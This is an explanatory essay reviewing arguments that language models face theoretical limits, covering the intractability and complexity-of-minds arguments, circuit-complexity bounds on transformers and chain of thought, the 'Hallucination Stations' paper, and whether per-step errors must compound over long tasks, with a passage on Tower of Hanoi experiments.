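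Van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because actual engineers have messier data than Dr. Ingenia and need much better results. Guerzhoy agrees that their version of the task is easier in those respects. But it is also harder, because it requires a method that works for every distribution, so its difficulty doesn't establish how difficult the real task is.

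Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that the systems built so far fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to reconcile with how language models perform. Choosing the next word of a text is a kind of human behaviour, and a modern model given the start of a sentence picks the writer's next token far more often than a random choice from its vocabulary would. No single test can refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit, but on this task modern models do meet the standard.

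Guerzhoy's rebuttal came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. That year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in an article for psychologists, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The theorem doesn't support such a comparison, even if we ignore the problem with D, because a proof of intractability gives no running time for inputs of any particular size.

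### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an engineer can sample from a distribution of human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith deny this for language, saying that no distribution could supply adequate training data.

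Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system in the way this would require.
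4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith emphasise that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averaging over space and time loses information about them, and non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversations have both features, since no two are quite alike and a remark can depend on something said an hour earlier. According to University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, Smith accepts that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules. He denies that it can discover the rules of any activity in an open environment, which he says human brains do every day.

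Rapaport objects that "cannot" has two meanings in this argument. It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method of modelling them could ever exist. The conclusion follows only from the second meaning, but most of the book's evidence is about existing mathematics and AI projects. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's result on the halting problem, but they give no proof of that kind. To rule out new mathematics, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution impossible. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He adds that a complex-systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

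Rapaport also rejects the premise that AGI requires emulating the brain. A program can produce the same outputs as another system while working differently inside, as two sorting methods do. There is also no generic human brain to copy, and people vary widely in ability, so an AI would only need to perform somewhere within the human range. It wouldn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks it more important that the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

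In Rapaport's view, Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they claim that even approximate models must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a problem for exact, long-range forecasts of a complex system. But a chatbot doesn't need to forecast a conversation to hold one, and people can't predict their own conversations in detail either. A chatbot needs to give a suitable reply now, and many replies may be suitable. If the other person says something unexpected, the model takes that as input and continues from there.

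Dependence on the distant past doesn't rule out statistical learning either. A transformer's attention can reach back to a remark from thousands of words earlier, and the model outputs probabilities, so it doesn't have to predict exactly which word a person will choose. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that probability helps machine learning models handle complex systems.

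Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, and predicted that inadequate models would fail at tasks such as understanding a pun. Language models have since learnt to hold long conversations and explain many puns. They still make mistakes, and "any given conversation" is a demanding standard, but they have improved a great deal without a complete theory of language.

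### What a sound proof would need

A proof that machine learning can't reach human-level intelligence would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Panigrahy and Sharan could prove something about human-level reasoning because they defined it precisely, though their definition was unusual. The Ingenia theorem has a precise standard of success, but nothing in its mathematics distinguishes human behaviour from any other source of examples.

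The proof would then have to show that this behaviour contains a hard problem, perhaps in the algorithms that people carry out. For example, somebody with a pencil and a secret key can encrypt a message, and a learner without the key can't predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that this approach would work. If the training examples include the person's written steps, the learning problem may become easier. If they leave out the secret key, the learner is guaranteed to fail, but this is uninteresting because another person without the key would fail too. He also thinks that nearly all the algorithms people follow may resemble known ones, in which case a learner could train on computer code for them.

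Finding some unlearnable behaviour wouldn't be enough to repair the proof of the Ingenia theorem. Its standard of success is an average over all situations, so a program that guessed randomly at encrypted messages and did well at everything else would easily pass. A repaired proof would have to show that learners gain almost no advantage across the whole of human behaviour, which seems false, or set a higher standard that requires success at particular tasks. The second option is more promising, but it would show only that AI falls short of people in certain respects.

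A sound proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions a learner starts with. A learner with suitable assumptions doesn't search blindly through possible programs, so it isn't enough to show that a blind search would take too long. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right assumptions for AGI, but no theorem shows that they don't exist. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain is a learning system that starts with biases supplied by evolution and acquires human behaviour within a few years. A proof would have to explain why engineers could never supply biases that work as well.

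Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, extends the point about evolution. If physical processes produced humans, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened. But a single success at one problem size doesn't show how quickly the work grows with size. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that a company could do the same with a data centre.

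In the same paper, Guerzhoy sorts arguments for scepticism about language models by the kind of limit they claim, and finds that a surprising number depend on whether models can learn something from a feasible amount of data. LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level language needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Large enough neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of such models, so the dispute is mainly about whether training on text will produce one. Experiments can provide evidence on that without a general proof. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that it is possible.

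## What can a transformer not compute, and does working in steps remove the limit?

Unlike human-like behaviour, a transformer can be defined mathematically, and researchers have used that definition to prove limits on what a single forward pass can compute. Most of these limits disappear, at least in theory, once the model can write out intermediate steps.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

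A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt makes a forward pass wider but not deeper. This suits parallel hardware but not tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Complexity theorists describe such computations with circuits, which are networks of gates that take 0s and 1s as input. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of one length only, so a general method needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC0 consists of the yes-or-no problems that some family can solve under these conditions:

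- The depth stays the same as n grows.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and every type except NOT can take any number of inputs.
- A simple program can generate the circuit for any n.

Circuits of this kind can add, multiply and sort numbers despite their fixed depth. Without MAJORITY gates they form a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits provably can't compute whether most of their input bits are 1.

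According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in AC0 if every number inside the network has a fixed number of bits, and only problems in TC0 if the number of bits can grow in proportion to log n. Theorists usually make the second assumption, which isn't far from practice, since log₂ n is only about 18 for a prompt of 256,000 tokens. To prove the TC0 limit, they replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention takes averages, which need MAJORITY gates. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

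TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. L lies inside P, the class it can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Most researchers expect these classes to differ, but nobody has proved that either L or P is larger than TC0. If TC0 equaled P, being limited to TC0 would not rule out any problem that ordinary computers solve quickly. Proofs that such classes differ are rare, and *Efficient adversaries* (2026) describes proving limits on circuits as a central open problem.

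The best-known examples of problems a transformer can't solve in a single pass depend on conjectures. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists two. One is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The other is simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Following the ball in a shell game with five cups is an example of the second problem, and it is as hard as the general case. If the relevant conjecture holds, no transformer can work out in one pass where the ball ends up when the list of swaps is long enough.

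### Finding a grandfather in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit on single-layer transformers without relying on a conjecture. Their proof concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n children, then the father of each of n mothers, and then asks for the father of Ann's mother. If g gives a child's mother and f gives a mother's father, the answer is f(g(Ann)).

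Attention weights at the position of the question depend on the token there, which identifies Ann, so the layer can find the sentence about Ann's mother. To find the right sentence about fathers, it also needs the mother's name, which that position doesn't have until the layer has finished. The layer would instead have to collect a summary of all the fathers at once, and there isn't room for one.

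Peng and colleagues made this precise by dividing the prompt among three people. Grace knows every child's mother, Faye knows every mother's father, and Xavier knows that the question is about Ann. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other.

1. Suppose Grace tells Xavier that Ann's mother is Mary. He still needs to know Mary's father.
2. Faye doesn't know that Mary is the one who matters. If any of n men could be the father of each mother, there are nⁿ possible lists of fathers. Faye needs n log₂ n bits to specify which list is correct.
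3. If she sends fewer bits, at least two different lists lead to the same message. They disagree about some mother, and if that mother is Mary, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.
4. The three of them can run a transformer layer together. Attention outputs a weighted average, which is one sum over all the tokens divided by another, so each person can add up the terms for their own part of the prompt. A layer has H attention heads, which are separate attention computations. For each head, Faye has to send d + 1 numbers of p bits, where d is the length of the head's output.
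5. Faye therefore sends only H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer can't answer every such question correctly.

With 32 heads, outputs of 128 numbers and 16-bit precision, Faye's message is 66,048 bits long, which is too short once there are more than about 5,300 mothers. With 10,000 mothers, the theorem guarantees that the layer gets at least 17% of questions wrong, averaged over random lists. This guaranteed minimum stays below one third however large n becomes.

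Peng and colleagues point out that composition plays little part in the proof. The same problem arises if a prompt lists many people's birthplaces and then asks where Einstein was born, provided the layer has to answer at the final question mark. The question mark doesn't contain Einstein's name, so the layer again has to find the name before it can look up the birthplace. A second layer can solve this, because the first can bring the name to the question mark's position for the second to use. Peng and colleagues accept that their result no longer holds for multiple layers, and modern models have dozens.

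### More layers and longer chains

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a version for any fixed number of layers, again without relying on a conjecture. For each number L, they designed a chain of L lookups that a transformer with L layers cannot complete unless its layers become much wider as the prompt grows. A transformer with L + 1 layers can complete the same chain with far narrower layers.

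The proof uses the fact that each token in a chatbot's network can draw only on earlier tokens. The task puts the facts needed last at the start of the prompt, so the network processes them without information about which will matter. If tokens could also draw on later ones, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

The theorem is stated for unbounded prompts, and it applies only when H × d × p is at most n^(1/16ᴸ). A single layer the size of the one in the grandfather example would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁷ tokens to meet this condition, and two such layers would need more than 10¹²⁰⁰. Transformers may well fail on much shorter prompts, but this proof gives no reason to expect a failure at any length that people will use.

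These results mean that a given transformer cannot solve some compositional problems in one pass. Quanta Magazine took them to mean that some compositional problems will always be beyond language models built on transformers, but Chen and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can solve their task if it writes out L intermediate steps. In the family example, the model would first write that Ann's mother is Mary, and could then look up Mary directly in the next pass.

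Peng and colleagues had found that if a single layer has to look up a father, then his father, and so on through a long enough chain, the number of steps it must write grows at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). For a list of a million people and a layer of the size used above, this expression is about 4, and the proof multiplies it by a constant well below 1, so the lower bound is valid but very weak.

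### How written steps become a computer's memory

Each token a model writes allows another forward pass, so total computation depth grows with the length of the chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power this adds, and Kolaitis and Sengupta include later refinements in their survey.

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
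| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can |

A chain of logarithmic length adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves this. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model writes 10 steps, each either 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can have a separate section for each. Each section checks whether its chain is the one the model would write and whether it leads to "yes". With 1,024 steps, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, and this shortcut no longer works.

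The shell game becomes easy when the model can take one step per input symbol. It writes down the ball's position after each swap, so it can work out each new position from just the previous one and the latest swap.

The result for unlimited steps comes from using the generated text as the tape of a Turing machine, which is Turing's model of a general computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, writes a new one, and moves left or right according to a fixed table of rules. A transformer can't go back and overwrite its text, but each new token can record what the head wrote, which way it moved, and the machine's new state. To continue, the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

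1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's position.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head was in the same cell.
3. Read the symbol that the head wrote at that step.

For example, suppose the head starts in cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is in cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B. If the head has never been in a cell, it reads whatever the cell held at the start.

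The second of these stages is difficult for attention because it produces averages, and the method needs sums. A net move of one cell to the right appears as 1/3 after three steps but as 1/5 after five. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore store a second number, one divided by the number of steps, which gives the pairs (1/3, 1/3) and (1/5, 1/5). They then rescale both pairs to a standard length, using an operation roughly like one that transformers already include. The two pairs become identical, while a net move of two cells gives a different pair, so attention can match positions exactly. A transformer can in this way reproduce t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens.

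Merrill and Sabharwal assumed a slightly idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is also enough when the number of steps is unlimited. In practice, a model's context window limits how much text it can draw on, much as a laptop has limited memory, although software can save notes elsewhere and retrieve them when needed. Speed is also a constraint, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

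### Padding and looping

Chain of thought is slow because the model must generate tokens one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied two alternatives that need no new weights in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. Padding adds blank tokens to the end of the prompt, so the network can compute at more positions in parallel. Looping runs the same block of layers several times, which makes the computation deeper.

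They proved that a transformer of fixed depth with a polynomial amount of padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Padding therefore lets a single pass reach its theoretical limit but not exceed it. Padding also partly removes the restriction that Chen and colleagues relied on, because blank tokens at the end can draw on the whole prompt.

A padded transformer can solve more problems if it also loops. With a number of loops proportional to log n, it can solve the one-way network problem, which is beyond a single pass if L is smaller than the class for which that problem is the hardest case. For an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10 loops, while the chain-of-thought method in the earlier paper needs a number of steps proportional to n², or a million. If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems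 in NC, the class theorists use for problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Unless NC equals P, some problems in P would still need long chains of dependent steps on any machine.

### Being able to compute something and learning to do it

To prove that a transformer can express a computation, researchers choose its weights by hand. Training has to find suitable weights from examples, and none of the proofs guarantees that it will. Haotian Ye cautioned that his result concerned what a model could do in theory, and the same therefore applies to all these theorems.

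For instance, Quanta Magazine reports that Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplication examples. The model then did very well on problems like those in its training data, which included pairs of three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit ones. But it was right only 2% of the time when multiplying four-digit numbers by three-digit ones.

Peng and colleagues offered an explanation based on complexity. Multiplying long numbers is an example of evaluating a circuit, and evaluating circuits in general is too hard for a single pass unless L equals P. But the circuits for multiplication are an easy special case, and multiplication is in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that some padded transformer can work out any digit of a product in one pass, however long the numbers are. So complexity theory doesn't explain why a model would fail at four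 digits. It is more likely that GPT-3 didn't learn a general method in training.

Sometimes a small change in how a model receives its data makes a method much easier to learn, even though the problem stays in the same complexity class. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, which is in TC0, using numbers of up to 20 digits and giving it extra information about each digit's position in the number. Quanta Magazine reports that the model could then add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information.

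### Is there a fixed horizon for reasoning?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo claims that reasoning has a depth limit, between 19 and 31, that training can't change. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal describe transformers that can continue correctly for any number of steps, as long as they have enough precision to track their position.

Part of the problem is that Guo defines depth as the number of tokens written multiplied by the number of layers. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a measured horizon of about 27, so it would pass its horizon before finishing a single token. Guo's experiments instead measured quantities such as the number of digits in an addition or moves in a path across a grid, so the figures of 19 to 31 are not measurements of depth as the theorem defines it.

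The proof also assumes that the model has a baseline error rate at each step and that errors amplify one another in a particular way. The formula for the horizon includes the term (1/ε) × ln(1/2ε), where ε is the baseline error rate. Better training can lower ε, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would raise the horizon about sixteenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training makes no difference.

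Guo also makes an algebraic mistake. Guo divides the network's capacity, which is proportional to d × log n, by log d, and says that this leaves log n "after cancellation". But d, the width of the network, doesn't cancel. In Llama-2 7B, where d is 4,096, keeping it would raise the estimate by a factor of more than 300.

Guo tested twelve models with no more than 13 billion weights, none of them trained for extended reasoning. Four had the same number of layers and the same width, and all four reached 27 on arithmetic, although different organisations had trained three of them. This suggests that a network's shape has some effect on how well models of this kind do. But Goldstein's transformer could add 100-digit numbers, while Guo's models failed at 19 to 29 digits, so changing the training or the way the digits are presented can change the length at which a model fails.

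### The proof in "Hallucination Stations"

The claim that agents have a mathematical limit reached a wide audience in January 2026, when Wired featured *Hallucination Stations*, a paper by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention compares every pair of tokens, which takes about N² × d operations regardless of the task. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a model can't carry out a task that needs more operations than this.

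According to Sikka and Sikka's Theorem 1, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if its prompt of N tokens includes a task of complexity n³ or more, where n is less than N. Their proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. That theorem shows that giving a computer sufficiently more time lets it solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Sikka and Sikka conclude that infinitely many tasks need more than N² × d operations, and that language models will get them wrong.

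The hierarchy theorem is sound, but the conclusion about models doesn't follow from it. Even for a single pass, the threshold of n³ is too low. Since n is less than N, n³ is less than N² × n, which is at most N² × d when n is at most d. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model the paper tested, d is 3,072, so a task of size 1,000 that takes n³ operations would fit within the paper's own estimate of the operations in one pass. One pass might still be unable to do the task, because a transformer's fixed depth can prevent it even when there are enough operations. The results about TC0 describe that restriction better than a count of operations does.

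A larger problem is that N² × d covers only reading the prompt and producing one token, whereas a reply can contain thousands. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt. This is about 6.4 billion per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights. If the model then writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs at least another 64 trillion operations, roughly 590 times as many as for the prompt. The total grows with every token, so the proof would have to account for the length of the reply.

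Sikka and Sikka don't believe that reasoning models, which write many tokens before answering, solve the problem. They cite an Apple study in which such models failed on larger puzzles, and they give two reasons. The first is that each token still involves the same basic operation, which may be too simple for the step it has to carry out. But a processor's basic operations are far simpler, and long sequences of them can compute anything computable. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the same is true of written tokens. The second reason is that models are allowed far fewer reasoning tokens than many complex tasks need. This is true of some tasks, but the limit depends on how long somebody lets the model run, and a larger allowance would raise it.

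They also use "hallucination" in an unusual way. They count even a right answer as a hallucination if the model gave it without carrying out the full computation.

### Checking their examples

Sikka and Sikka's first example is a request to list every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are nᵏ strings, so any method has to output nᵏ lines. They say that counting the strings presents the same difficulty, but that only requires calculating nᵏ. For two tokens and strings of length 100, the answer is 2¹⁰⁰, which repeated squaring gives in eight multiplications.

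Their second example is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, though Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. The reply has n² entries, and the textbook method takes about 2n operations for each. If a model the size of theirs spends at least one token on each entry, it performs at least 6.4 billion operations per entry, which would be enough for matrices with billions of rows. The model might still make arithmetic mistakes, but not because it had too few operations.

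They also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as long as doing the task. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. One can check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B by choosing a random column r of 0s and 1s and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes a number of operations proportional to n². If C is wrong, each check detects the error with probability at least 1/2, so 20 independent checks would all miss it with probability less than one in a million.

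The third example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and Sikka and Sikka say that verifying a claimed shortest route means comparing it with all of them, unless the checker uses approximations or other shortcuts. But an exact method by Michael Held and Richard Karp avoids this. For each set of cities and each choice of last city, it keeps only the shortest path that begins at the start, visits the whole set and ends at that city, because a longer path through the same cities to the same end can't be part of the best route. For n cities, there are about 2ⁿ sets, n possible last cities and up to n ways to extend each path, so the method takes around n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, this is about 4 × 10⁸, less than one two-hundredth of the operations that Llama-3.2-3B used on the 17-token prompt.

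A language model would be a poor choice for carrying out 400 million steps in writing, but an agent with tools could write a short program and have an ordinary processor run it. Theorem 1 explicitly includes agents, but its proof counts only the operations inside the model. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, is stronger than what Vishal Sikka says in the article. He told Wired that a "pure LLM" has an inherent limitation, but that people can build components around it to overcome this. Harmonic, co-founded by Tudor Achim, builds such a system for mathematics. Its models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a separate program check every step.

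### Limits that apply to every computer

Any fixed limit on the number of operations puts some tasks out of reach. This part of Sikka and Sikka's argument holds, and it follows from the hierarchy theorem without any facts about language models. The limit could apply to a model that may write at most a million tokens, a laptop that must finish by tomorrow, or a person working by hand for an afternoon. Listing every string of 100 bits at a billion strings per second would take about 40 trillion years. Finding the shortest tour of 60 cities with the Held–Karp method would take around 4 × 10²¹ steps.

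Whether a problem can be solved in a given number of steps depends on the method. At a billion steps per second, finding the shortest route through 20 cities by comparing every route would take nearly two years, while the Held–Karp method would take less than half a second. Researchers have found routes and proved them shortest for some much larger sets, including one with 85,900 points in 2006, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. These methods may still be slow on the worst cases, and a language model that ran the same software would have the same limitation.

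## Must small errors add up until long tasks fail?

A model that has enough steps to finish a task can still get one of them wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this alone makes today's language models unfit for long outputs. If a model makes a mistake with probability e at each token, the chance that it writes n tokens without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a critique of the argument, uses an e of 1% as its example. The chance is then 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would have about the same chance after 10,000 tokens.

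The formula seems to apply to any system that produces its output one piece at a time, so people have used it to argue for a limit on what all such systems can do, not just to criticize particular models.

### What the formula assumes

The chance of a flawless run is always the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. LeCun's version of this formula uses the same number for every factor and counts any flawed run as a failure. It therefore assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never repaired.

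Real errors cluster. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model that misreads a constraint early in a long answer, so that everything that depends on it tends to fail together. For a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless runs more common. Suppose a model gets 10% of the steps wrong on one task in ten and makes no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of 1,000-step tasks.

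Some tokens also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes one error rate for a few key tokens and another for the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the model almost never gets the others wrong, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time. The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, though more slowly, since longer tasks usually contain more key tokens.

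Repairing errors makes the biggest difference. If a model, or the software around it, catches and fixes 99% of errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting mistake, instead of one in 100. Success over 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to about 90%, though over 10,000 steps it falls to 37%. Fixing 99% of errors therefore allows tasks to be about 100 times longer at the same success rate. Success stays high at any length only if repair improves as tasks get longer.

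Agents repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent can learn from a failed test or an error message that something is wrong, and try again. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

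### Errors that breed errors

A mistake that stays in the text can also make later mistakes more likely. (Coveney and Succi's argument for a "wall" also involves accumulating errors.) Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

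Small models that were almost perfect on the first turn became inaccurate much sooner than large ones. To test whether earlier mistakes were the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on a late turn. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely did not. One of these, GPT-5, managed more than 1,000 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best.

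A plausible reason for the effect is that a network trained to predict text tends to continue a text full of mistakes with more of them, because such texts usually continue that way. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) offers a similar explanation for its finding that models predicted the last digit of a product better when the digits before it were correct.

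*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how fast this could grow. If every earlier error adds a little to the chance of the next, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate on error-free text and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 0.1% and c at 1%, the rate would be 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The paper presents this as a qualitative picture and doesn't fit it to data. The effect doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first error, but it could make recovery less likely.

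Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula but reach a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show up on a test with short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

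A model's accuracy per step can depend on the length of the task, though. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic where each result feeds into the next. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model ran each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model also did worse on the longer version. Zhao traced most of the effect in Qwen3-8B to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, rather than to the request for more answers. So an error rate measured on short tasks can be too low for long ones, even at the start of the task.

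### Two results from the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a useful test because researchers can make it as long as they like. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this and three other puzzles, using software to check every move. The models could solve small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, it had reached zero by 10 disks. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in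 the prompt barely helped. Many readers concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

A small, constant error rate would produce a similar collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will solve 5 disks 73% of the time, 7 disks 28% of the time and 10 disks 0.003% of the time. Failing at 10 disks therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the method. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 5-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11.

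Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from how Apple ran the tests. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the scoring still counted them as failures. The tallest towers required more text than the models could output. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one. The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct, but the output limit explains less than Lawsen suggested. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk solution would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 Apple allowed, but a 10-disk solution would need only about 10,000.

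Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and made all 1,048,575 required moves without an error.

The system makes a fresh call to the model for each move. The model sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, so old mistakes can't make new ones more likely. The model answers each question several times, and the system accepts the first answer to get m votes ahead of every other. The system also throws out replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these are more likely to be wrong.

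Voting works so well because the odds multiply. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. For any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by m, swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the right answer wins by m. The swapped sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵐ times as likely, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ to 1.

With p at 99% and a required lead of three votes, the odds in favor of the correct move are 970,299 to 1 at each step. The chance of a perfect solution over the million moves is then about 34%. Raising the required lead to four increases that chance to about 99%. With one vote per move, it would be around 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so this kind of repair can keep up with longer tasks with modest extra computation.

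The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain position, the wrong move will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves took noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest, which they saw as a possible sign of correlated errors, but the model still made the correct move each time.

People had also done the hardest part in advance by dividing the task into moves and supplying the strategy. Software engineering is seldom so easy to divide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives, as an example of a long task, debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that forgot everything after each step would struggle to do this. The million-step result refutes the claim that errors must accumulate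 in any long computation by a language model, but it does not provide a general method for avoiding them.

### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

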